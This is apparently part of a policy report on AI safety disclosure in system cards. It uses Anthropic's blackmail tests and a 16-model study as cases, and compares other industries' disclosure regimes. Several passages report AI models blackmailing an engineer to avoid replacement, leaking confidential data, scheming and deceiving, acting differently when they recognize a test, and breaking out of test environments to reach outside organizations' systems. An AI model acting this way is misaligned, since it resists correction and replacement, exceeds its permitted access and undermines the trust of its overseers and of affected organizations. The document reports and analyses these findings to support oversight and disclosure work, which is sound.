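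### What a template can't reach

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. The template can't make a developer test thoroughly. A developer that spent one afternoon trying to draw out a model's abilities could earn full credit on elicitation by describing that afternoon in detail. The description would still be useful, because readers could give less weight to a low score. They could also compare that afternoon with the work described in one of STREAM's example answers, which took six full-time researchers eight weeks.

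A developer can also improve its grade by leaving tests out. Graders score only the tests that appear in the card, so a developer could drop its most worrying test without being marked down, and its grade would rise if it would otherwise have reported that test carelessly. The developer in the biological example could fill in five rows perfectly and never mention the sixth test.

It is even harder for a template to require disclosure of findings that nobody anticipated. For example, models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported this behavior in its own testing and said it can reduce confidence in the results. None of STREAM's 28 criteria mentions the problem. The closest criterion covers notable uncertainties in interpreting the results, but it depends on staff deciding that what they saw was notable.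 A later version could cover this behavior, but by then models may be doing something else that the template doesn't cover.

A fixed list can also influence what people consider a complete evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges this danger in its own format, and does not judge whether a score is good enough for safety. Critics call disclosures "safetywashing" if they make a company look safe without making its models safer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a company would find selective disclosure harder to sustain if its card had to agree with its usage policy and license. This requirement might expose a contradiction between the documents, but it would not reveal a test that all three left out.

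Companies may also report more each year without covering the most important subjects. Partnership on AI's 2026 study of 13 developers found that the public knew more than ever about how people use AI models and how the models might affect jobs, but still didn't know how common harms and serious incidents were (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

### Worst findings, missing tests and withheld details

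A template could include an open-ended item in which each developer describes the findings that most worried its safety staff. This would give developers a place to report unexpected behavior. But a company could easily evade the requirement by listing only mild problems, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it knew of anything worse.

The item would be harder to evade if the safety staff or an outside assessor wrote it, and if a senior executive confirmed in writing that the company knew of no more serious finding. In California, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk could then lead to a fine. The template could also require a model's best score on a dangerous task as well as its average, because the best score is more relevant to a determined attacker, who can keep trying. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run.

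A list of tests not run would address the missing sixth row. It has to start from a common list, since the number of tests a company could have run is endless. For each test, the company would answer "run", "not run" or "started but not finished", with a reason for the last two. Without the third answer, a company might abandon a test when the early results looked bad and say that it had never completed it. An auditor could compare these answers with the company's internal records, which would be much easier than judging whether the company had chosen its worst findings honestly.

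The pre-systems card would extend this to tests that aren't on the common list. If a developer published its plan before development and its results at release, readers could see which planned tests were missing from the results. Companies would probably object that publishing the plan would reveal to competitors what they were building, and they sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. They could instead give the plan to an outside body, which would report any dropped tests when the model came out. This would still not catch a company that never planned a test.

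Developers would run some tests without publishing them, so the template also needs a statement of what they withheld and why. California already requires developers to describe redactions in general terms, but only for documents that the law requires. A template could apply the same rule to every test on the common list. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a scoring system that could encourage this by giving partial credit for redactions that a company explains and little or none for what it doesn't report. However, an explanation such as "we removed the section on this pathogen" could show attackers where to look, so developers would sometimes have to describe the material only in broad terms.

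A reason such as "security" is also easy to give and hard to check. The best answer so far is STREAM's requirement that an independent body see the material and vouch for it, provided the body can say publicly when it disagrees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a weaker arrangement for assessors who work inside a company. The developer could block them from publishing their findings, but the purpose and dates of the assessment would still become public. If the developer in the example blocked publication, customers would not learn the biological result, but they would know that outsiders had examined the model for biological risks and that the findings had not been published, and they could ask the company why.

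## Whether a shared floor would reduce the penalty for candor

The penalty for candor is one reason companies might redact results, block publication or skip tests. The bad press is easy to document, and there are some examples of political attacks, but there is hardly any public evidence of lost customers.

The best-known case began in May 2025, when Anthropic described a blackmail test in the system card for Claude Opus 4. A month later it published similar tests of its competitors' models, so the case also gives some idea of what happens to the penalty when such results are public for other companies too.

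### The blackmail test

Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to company emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. Anthropic reported that the model did this in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models had also attempted blackmail, but less often.

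Anthropic included several caveats in the card. It had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision makers. Anthropic summed up its wider assessment of the model's behavior by writing that "we don't believe that these concerns constitute a major new risk".

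Anthropic also reported in the card that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early version of the model and advised against deploying it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which the company later reduced. It acknowledged that it had not repeated Apollo's tests on the final model.

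### The headlines

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) and Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025) appeared the day after the release. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* combined the 84% figure and Apollo's finding in one headline, although they came from different versions of the model. Quartz wrote that Anthropic had "admitted" a related finding, although the company had volunteered it.

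The coverage was mostly accurate, and both Axios and Nolan explained that the scenario was fictional. But readers couldn't tell whether other companies' models would do the same, because no competitor had published a comparable result.

The card also earned Anthropic some praise. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had launched its models with a full safety report, while Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing ones. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the blackmail passage on his blog and called the document "so much fun". These reactions suggest that failing to publish can also hurt a company's reputation, at least when a competitor has just published a long card.

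### Whether it cost Anthropic any business

Anthropic's sales grew sharply over the following year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which draws on public records, reports that annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, in June, largely because of its early focus on business customers.

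Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to less than 50% in the third quarter of 2026, shortly after the company made another unflattering disclosure. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to unpopular models, concerns about data retention and an impressive release from OpenAI. The clearest warning about lost customers in Anthropic's stock market filing concerns its dispute with the Pentagon, which followed the company's refusal to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

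None of this rules out a commercial penalty. Anthropic might have grown faster without the blackmail headlines, and a few cautious customers could have left unnoticed. But any loss was too small to show in the public figures.

Anthropic may also be a poor guide to what other companies would face. Its president, Daniela Amodei, argues that the market rewards safety, because "No one says 'we want a less safe product'", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She has an obvious interest in that claim, but talking openly about danger does seem to help Anthropic stand out. The State of AI, a commentary site, said this is why the company has unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk. A competitor without that reputation might lose more by disclosing the same finding, and just expecting to lose more could be enough to keep it quiet.

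If every company had to publish its bad results, Anthropic might face less criticism for publishing its own, but it might also lose some of the credit for being unusually open, which is awkward for supporters of a floor.

### The same test on sixteen models

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which reported similar experiments on 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without human approval. The researchers ran each model 100 times in each version of the scenario.

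In some versions of the experiment, the model learned that the company would replace it later that day. In others, the researchers gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, and the company then began pursuing a different one. A separate scenario tested for corporate espionage by giving the model a chance to leak confidential blueprints to a competitor that shared its goal.

| Model | Blackmail, with replacement threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement threat only | Espionage, with goal conflict only |
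|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | About 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model attempted blackmail.

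These results support the complaint that candor is penalized. GPT-4.1, which had no system card, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose card came late, both turned out to attempt blackmail at high rates, yet only Anthropic had made headlines for it. This doesn't mean OpenAI or Google hid anything, since neither is known to have run such a test.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Claude. The researchers had developed the scenarios on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, revising the prompts to make those models more likely to misbehave, but did not search for scenarios where competitors' models would do worse. They also left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because those models often misunderstood the scenario, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*.

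### Whether the coverage changed

At first, news coverage shifted from Anthropic to the industry as a whole. A month after its headline about "Anthropic's new AI model", Fortune (2025) attributed the behavior to "leading AI models". VentureBeat also treated it as an industry-wide problem, and TechCrunch did so explicitly in its headline. The headline of Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* named no company, though the article introduced the experiment with Claude.

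The association with Claude persisted. Almost a year later, Space Daily published *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026). The article mentioned similar behavior in models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but the headline named only Claude, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same rate.

The follow-up also exposed Anthropic to political criticism for running the experiment. In a 2026 interview covered in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result" and that nobody had seen the behavior outside tests. His criticism was partly fair, since the scenario was contrived, but Anthropic had said so itself and explained that it revised the prompts. A company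 that kept its methods private would have given Sacks less to criticize.

These few articles can't establish how the press as a whole behaved. In the follow-up, one company also tested all the models and published the results together, which made a headline about "leading AI models" natural. But under a disclosure floor, each company would publish its own results separately.

### Two disclosures in July 2026

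A case from 2026 comes closer to those conditions. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems, and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

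Reporters quickly connected the two disclosures. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second major lab that month to disclose real hacks by its models, and Willison (2026) called the incidents "something of a pattern". bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) discussed both companies, so the other company's disclosure gave readers context, but the headline named only Anthropic and its models.

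Anthropic also found more to report when it searched more thoroughly. Its July review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some that had internet access. The company found a fourth incident while collecting records to share with METR, and then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That search found no further cases as serious.

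In October Anthropic reported less serious misbehavior, and *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) covered the strangest example. The White House then said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. Anthropic's disclosure brought it another embarrassing headline but may also have led to a rule for its competitors.

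The 2026 cases involved real organizations and government websites, so Anthropic had people to notify and could not have kept everything quiet as easily as it could have withheld a test result. The cases are better evidence of how reporters treat a second company than of why a company chooses to disclose.

### Three parts of the penalty

The penalty for candor can have three causes: the company is the only one to report a problem, the problem is alarming in itself, and the company's result is worse than its competitors'. A shared floor would affect each cause differently.

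A shared floor would help most with the isolation of being the only company to disclose. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had published blackmail results for their own models in the spring of 2025, reporters could have compared them with Claude's, and some would have written about the industry instead of one company. The June 2025 headlines support this, although the July 2026 coverage suggests that each company would still be named in headlines about its own findings. The June articles spread attention across the industry, which loosely fits the three-lab example's assumption that companies share a fixed amount of criticism, but nobody has measured how much attention each company received.

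The findings would still be alarming under a shared floor. A story about AI systems that attempt blackmail is perhaps more frightening when it concerns several companies' products, because readers can no longer assume that they can avoid the problem by choosing another model. Companies could face more public distrust and more demands for regulation as a group. Some of that may be justified, and a floor that spared companies from it would hide a real problem. But a company that expects the whole industry to suffer has a reason to oppose a floor, even if it would suffer no more than its competitors.

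A shared floor could increase the penalty for candor by making companies easier to compare. If every company reported the same test, journalists could quickly rank them, and whoever chose the test would largely decide which company looked dangerous. Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate when the only pressure was the threat of replacement, at 86% compared with about 0% for GPT-4.1. In the espionage test, however, GPT-4.1 leaked the blueprints in 99% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 57%.

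Small differences would also attract more attention than they deserve. With 100 runs, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the blackmail results for GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 were effectively tied. A model that recognized tests more often could also rank higher without being safer. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, the model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in an evaluation.

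A bad ranking penalizes candor when a company comes last because its staff tried harder to draw out bad behavior. But if its model really is more dangerous than competing models, customers should know, and losing some of them would give the company a reason to fix it. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on LessWrong, suggests measuring how long it takes people to elicit a behavior. Publishing that time beside each result would help readers tell whether a bad result reflects a dangerous model or a thorough test, as long as companies measured it the same way.

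Stock market filings already have a disclosure floor, since every company that sells shares to the American public must list its main risks. When Anthropic filed in October 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) called the company's list the "wildest" in history and compared its 69,800 words with 15,600 for Meta. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counted 93 pages of risks against 38 for SpaceX. Reporters singled Anthropic out for disclosing more than others, even though all of these companies had to disclose risks. A floor for system cards would probably leave companies with the same problem whenever they published more than the minimum.

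### The first company to publish

Developers release models at different times, so even under a floor, one company would usually be the first to report a new kind of problem. In 2025 about four weeks passed between the Claude Opus 4 card and the 16-model study. In July 2026 OpenAI faced the news alone for nine days. If the next company to run a test has no major release planned for six months, the first could be the only one with a bad result for that long.

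The companies could reduce this problem by publishing certain results on a common date, perhaps every quarter. But customers would then have to wait for information about models they were already using, and California doesn't let large developers delay their summaries of catastrophic risk. A common date would therefore work better for a new test of models already on the market than for a new model's system card.

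When a test gives a worrying result, a developer could instead run it on competitors' public models before release and include those results in its own card. If Anthropic had done this in May 2025, the first headlines might have looked more like those in June. But the developer would have to pay for the extra work, and competitors could object that it had designed the test to favor itself. An outside evaluator that tested every company's models would be more credible. Neither approach would help with a danger that only the newest model posed, since there would be no comparable result to publish.

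### How to measure the effect

Researchers could test much of this by tracking news coverage of one finding, such as blackmail in tests, as more companies report it. For each article, they would record whether the headline named one company, several or none, and whether the text mentioned other developers' results. If a shared floor made companies less likely to be singled out, the share of headlines naming only one company should fall after the second and third companies report, though the total number of alarming articles might not.

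The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents could supply some of the articles. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Researchers would need to compare findings of similar severity and adjust for the extra coverage that well-known companies attract whatever they publish.

Commercial harm is harder to isolate because a system card usually comes out on the same day as a new model, and customers respond to both. Disclosures made between releases, like those of July 2026, would provide a cleaner test. For publicly traded companies, researchers could look at how share prices moved around such disclosures. They could also show business customers the same bad result with and without competitors' results, and ask which product they would buy.

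The most important measure of a shared floor's effect would be what companies publish. If the floor lowers the penalty for candor, developers that now say little should begin to report bad results, and those that already report them should not cut their system cards back to the minimum.

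## What happened when other industries agreed to disclose

AI companies have never had a minimum standard for disclosure, so nobody can measure how one would affect their system cards. Drug makers, chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities and large listed companies have all tried something similar. The evidence on their behavior varies in quality, but withholding information was harder for companies when someone outside could penalize them for it.

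### Clinical trials

If a drug company runs five trials and publishes only the two that went well, doctors get a false picture of the drug. A 1997 US law required companies to register some trials of treatments for serious conditions, and the National Library of Medicine opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. But the law did not cover many trials and set no standard for how informative an entry had to be.

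In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, including The Lancet and The New England Journal of Medicine, would stop considering unregistered clinical trials for publication. ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* gave sponsors until September 13, 2005, to register trials already under way. If a trial began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005, sponsors had to register it before the first patient joined. Each entry had to state the treatments, the hypothesis, the main outcome measure, the planned number of patients and the source of funding.

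*Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008) reports that companies and researchers resisted at first because they thought registration would be burdensome and stifle competition. The editors replied that greater public confidence would make up for the drawbacks. They didn't need the companies to agree, because a company that wants doctors to prescribe its drug usually wants a leading journal to publish the trial.

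In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of registered trials rose 73%, from 13,153 on May 20 to 22,714 on October 11, mostly because of a spike around the September 13 deadline. The 1997 law can't explain this, because commercial sponsors' registrations of trials of a kind it didn't cover rose from 77 before the deadline to 1,348 by October.

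The quality of the entries varied, however. In May, 91% of Merck's entries gave only a vague name for the drug. That month ICMJE (2005) warned that editors would treat uninformative fields as inadequate, and by October Merck's figure was below 1%. Pfizer's was still 11%. The registry did not make companies fill in the main outcome measure, though the editors had asked for it, and companies left it blank in 24% of new entries. Pfizer completed it in 99% of its entries and Novartis in 3%.

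The editors also published some unregistered trials. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study that found 28% of the trials published in ten leading journals were unregistered. In Japan, registrations peaked at the September 2005 deadline and then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. Some of that fall was to be expected, since the deadline had brought in a backlog of older trials.

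Even so, this is probably the most encouraging case for a voluntary minimum, and the timing of registration was an important part of the design. A sponsor has to register before it knows whether the drug works, when it still hopes to publish. If the trial fails, the sponsor may no longer care about publishing, but the trial is already on the public record.

The journals had much less power to make sponsors report results, because a sponsor that didn't want to publish could choose not to submit a paper. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring sponsors of many trials to post a summary of results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. Compliance was poor at first. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that sponsors had posted results on time for 13.4% of the trials the law probably covered, and had posted them, on time or late, for 38.3% by September 2013.

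Regulations that took effect in 2017 clarified the duty to report clinical trial results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report under these rules. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of the trials and, counting late reports, for 63.8%. Compliance was not improving, and the paper attributed the poor record to a lack of enforcement. In 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results posted, and reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duties.

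The FDA can fine sponsors but had not done so by April 2026. Columbia Gorge News reported that none of the agency's 232 preliminary notices since 2013 or eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021 had led to a civil penalty. The agency sent two more noncompliance letters in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

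DeVito and colleagues found that companies complied with the requirement to report trial results more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, which usually have less money at stake in a drug. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that for trials completed in France in 2021, sponsors had made results available within three years for 69% of private-sector trials and 21% of public-sector ones. The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results, and some surely do, but much of the failure to report may be neglect, which a company with compliance staff can avoid more easily than a university department can. If that also holds for AI, frontier developers should be able to meet a modest minimum of disclosure without much trouble.

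### Chemicals

Jennifer Nash observed in a study of trade association codes that associations tend to impose them on members in industries the public distrusts or thinks unsafe. The American chemical industry fits this description. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

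The program had six codes with more than 100 management practices. For example, a company had to work on reducing its waste, but it set its own target. Each year it graded its own progress and sent the grades, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check them. A board member described the approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program but had never done so, partly because of antitrust law.

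King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other companies. The comparison was possible because federal law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not their owners are members. The data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, owned by about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

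King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because some are far more toxic than others. Since large plants release more, they predicted each plant's releases from its number of employees and its line of business, and counted a plant as dirty if it released more than predicted. They then combined the plants into a score for each company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

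Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved no faster. They improved more slowly in one kind of statistical model, but the difference was not significant in another, which depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore wary of concluding that the program had done harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the program.

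King and Lenox thought membership could act as a "smoke screen" that made companies look alike, so a heavy polluter could join and point to the program when someone complained. That explanation is plausible, and an AI company could do the same with a standards body that let it join without publishing results. But members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully, and the program may have improved things the study didn't measure, such as worker safety.

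The association had tightened the program by 2002, replacing the codes with a management system and adding a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to an industry statement in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Writing in the trade press, Basta later called the program's mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". King says his research with Lenox helped the program achieve its promise, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which cites a federal report in support. This evidence does not establish that pollution fell faster under outside checks, because the King and Lenox data end in 1996.

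### Nuclear power

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, beyond what the law required. INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant, and in 1991 it did so about once every 17 months.

INPO does not publish these evaluations. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO sent them to its member utilities and that this created peer pressure on badly run plants. INPO also sent them to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covered plant damage and the cost of buying replacement power. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had to read them but could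 not take copies or base regulatory action on them.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had no legal authority over the utilities, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did. King and Lenox write that INPO twice chose to reveal its assessment to the NRC, which then inspected the plants and in one case ordered a shutdown.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and credited INPO with a major part in transforming nuclear safety. The title fits the utilities' position, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Rees's evidence is rich, but there were no similar utilities outside INPO to compare with its members, as there were for chemicals. Operators might have improved without INPO after such a frightening accident and with a regulator watching them.

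INPO told GAO that wider distribution would make the utilities less candid. It said a utility that had to answer to the public would become defensive and aim to meet requirements instead of seeking excellence. Companies in the OECD's reporting framework made much the same objection to rankings. INPO used secrecy to keep utilities from being penalized for candor, which may have helped safety but left the public no better informed.

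INPO's private warnings even reduced what the regulator published. Over two years, the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange of findings could also reduce what governments publish if they came to rely on it.

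### Climate reporting

An international body of financial regulators set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015. In 2017 the task force produced something much like a shared template, recommending that companies report on their governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets for climate risk. Companies could declare their support without reporting on every item, and the task force had no power to punish them. Investors could in principle have treated a missing item as bad news.

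Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained a language model to sort the climate statements in companies' reports, and concluded in *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* that companies' support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk. Supporters often rearranged information they already published to fit the template, and favored the categories whose required disclosures were least material. Hugging Face users have treated model cards in much the same way.

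In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) examined how vague companies' climate commitments were. Their data came from 14,584 annual reports published between 2010 and 2020, according to their summary of the work. Only targeted engagement, in which investors press particular companies about the climate, was associated with less vagueness. Investors may have chosen companies that were already inclined to be specific, so the pressure did not necessarily cause the difference.

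Regulators still found the template useful. In 2022 Britain began to require large companies to report in line with the TCFD recommendations. In 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board built the recommendations into a standard that governments can make compulsory, and the task force disbanded. The data on cheap talk end in 2020, so they can't show whether legal requirements made companies' disclosures more specific.

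### Four conditions

Four conditions might explain why some of these arrangements worked better than others: a gatekeeper that controls something members need, items that outsiders can measure, outside checks, and a credible threat of regulation.

| | Trial registration | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | TCFD while voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the information | The public | The trade association | Members, an insurer and NRC inspectors | Investors and the public |
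| Gatekeeper | Journals, which could refuse a paper | None; expulsion possible but unused | The NRC, which could shut a plant | None, though investors could apply pressure |
| Measurable items | Yes, in defined fields | Few; companies set their own targets | Yes, against INPO's criteria | Some |
| Outside checks | Registry staff and editors | Not required | INPO's teams, with the NRC behind them | Not required |
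| Threat of regulation | Real; a limited law already existed | General | Strong and specific | Growing |
| Result | Entries up 73% in five months | Members improved no faster than others | Large safety gains, according to Rees | Selective reporting |

All four industries faced some threat of regulation, so a general threat doesn't seem to be enough. The two more successful arrangements also had a gatekeeper and someone outside the company who checked its work. King's *Promise and Peril* similarly says that effective programs rely on impartial evaluation and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government action, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

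Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tend to appear together. The comparison also favors the journals, because registering a trial is much easier than cutting pollution. Compliance was only partial even when a law required sponsors to post results, which is harder than registering a trial and potentially embarrassing.

Frontier AI now meets some of these conditions. Three states have passed disclosure laws, STREAM has made many items measurable, and the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors. But nobody yet can withhold something every AI company wants, as the journals could withhold publication from sponsors.

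### Who could be the gatekeeper for AI

Cloud providers control the computing power that most developers need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed that they help governments regulate AI by keeping records, verifying what customers do and in some cases enforcing the rules. A provider could also refuse to host a model that had no adequate system card. But Google develops frontier models itself, Amazon and Microsoft have large investments in companies that do, and xAI has built its own data centers. A provider that refused a model would also be turning away one of its biggest customers, a greater loss than a journal takes when it rejects a paper.

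Insurers were already part of the nuclear system. In 2024, Cristian Trout cited nuclear power as the precedent for a proposal that developers of frontier models be liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit and be required to carry insurance against them. An insurer with its own money at stake would have good reason to ask to see any bad test results. However, it could keep them to itself, as the nuclear insurer did, and it would have almost no past losses to base its prices on. Without a legal requirement, a rich developer could also go uninsured.

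Public buyers have come closest to acting. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain basic documentation, including model, system or data cards, when buying large language models. The aim was to check that models were truthful and politically neutral. A company could satisfy the request with a card that contained little about dangerous capabilities. Agencies could instead make publishing a defined list of test results a condition of the contract. But a government is an awkward gatekeeper because it has other aims as a customer. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a developer that depended on the government's goodwill might hesitate to publish something officials disliked.

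Large private customers, such as banks and hospital groups, could write the same list into their contracts. A bank that did this alone would mostly deprive itself of a good model, so it would need others to join, as the 11 journals did. App stores could also require the list, as Apple has required privacy labels, which app developers fill in themselves, since December 2020. But AI companies also sell through their own websites and directly to other businesses, so losing a place in an app store would hurt them less than it would hurt a game developer.

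The proposal for the NeurIPS conference to reject poorly documented safety claims copies the journals most directly, but companies don't need a conference's approval to release a model.

A gatekeeper for AI companies would do well to follow the journals and require a commitment before the results are known. A company already knows its results when it finishes a system card, but a requirement for something like Partnership on AI's pre-systems card would make it commit itself while it still expected good ones. The analogy is imperfect because a drug trial has one protocol and a main outcome fixed in advance, while AI developers invent new tests when a model behaves unexpectedly.

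The comparison with nuclear power is weaker because AI companies face more competition than utilities did. Regulation shielded utilities from much of it, as King and Lenox point out, so a utility that admitted a fault to its peers had little fear of losing customers to them. AI companies continually compete for the same customers. They may also find it harder to believe that one company's accident would ruin them all, although Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on a whole industry.

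AI also has nothing like the federal record of toxic releases. Without that record, outsiders would have had only the chemical companies' assessments of themselves, and Responsible Care might have looked like a success. The nearest equivalent would be an outside body that ran the same tests on every company's models and published the scores, whether or not the company had agreed to a voluntary minimum for disclosure.
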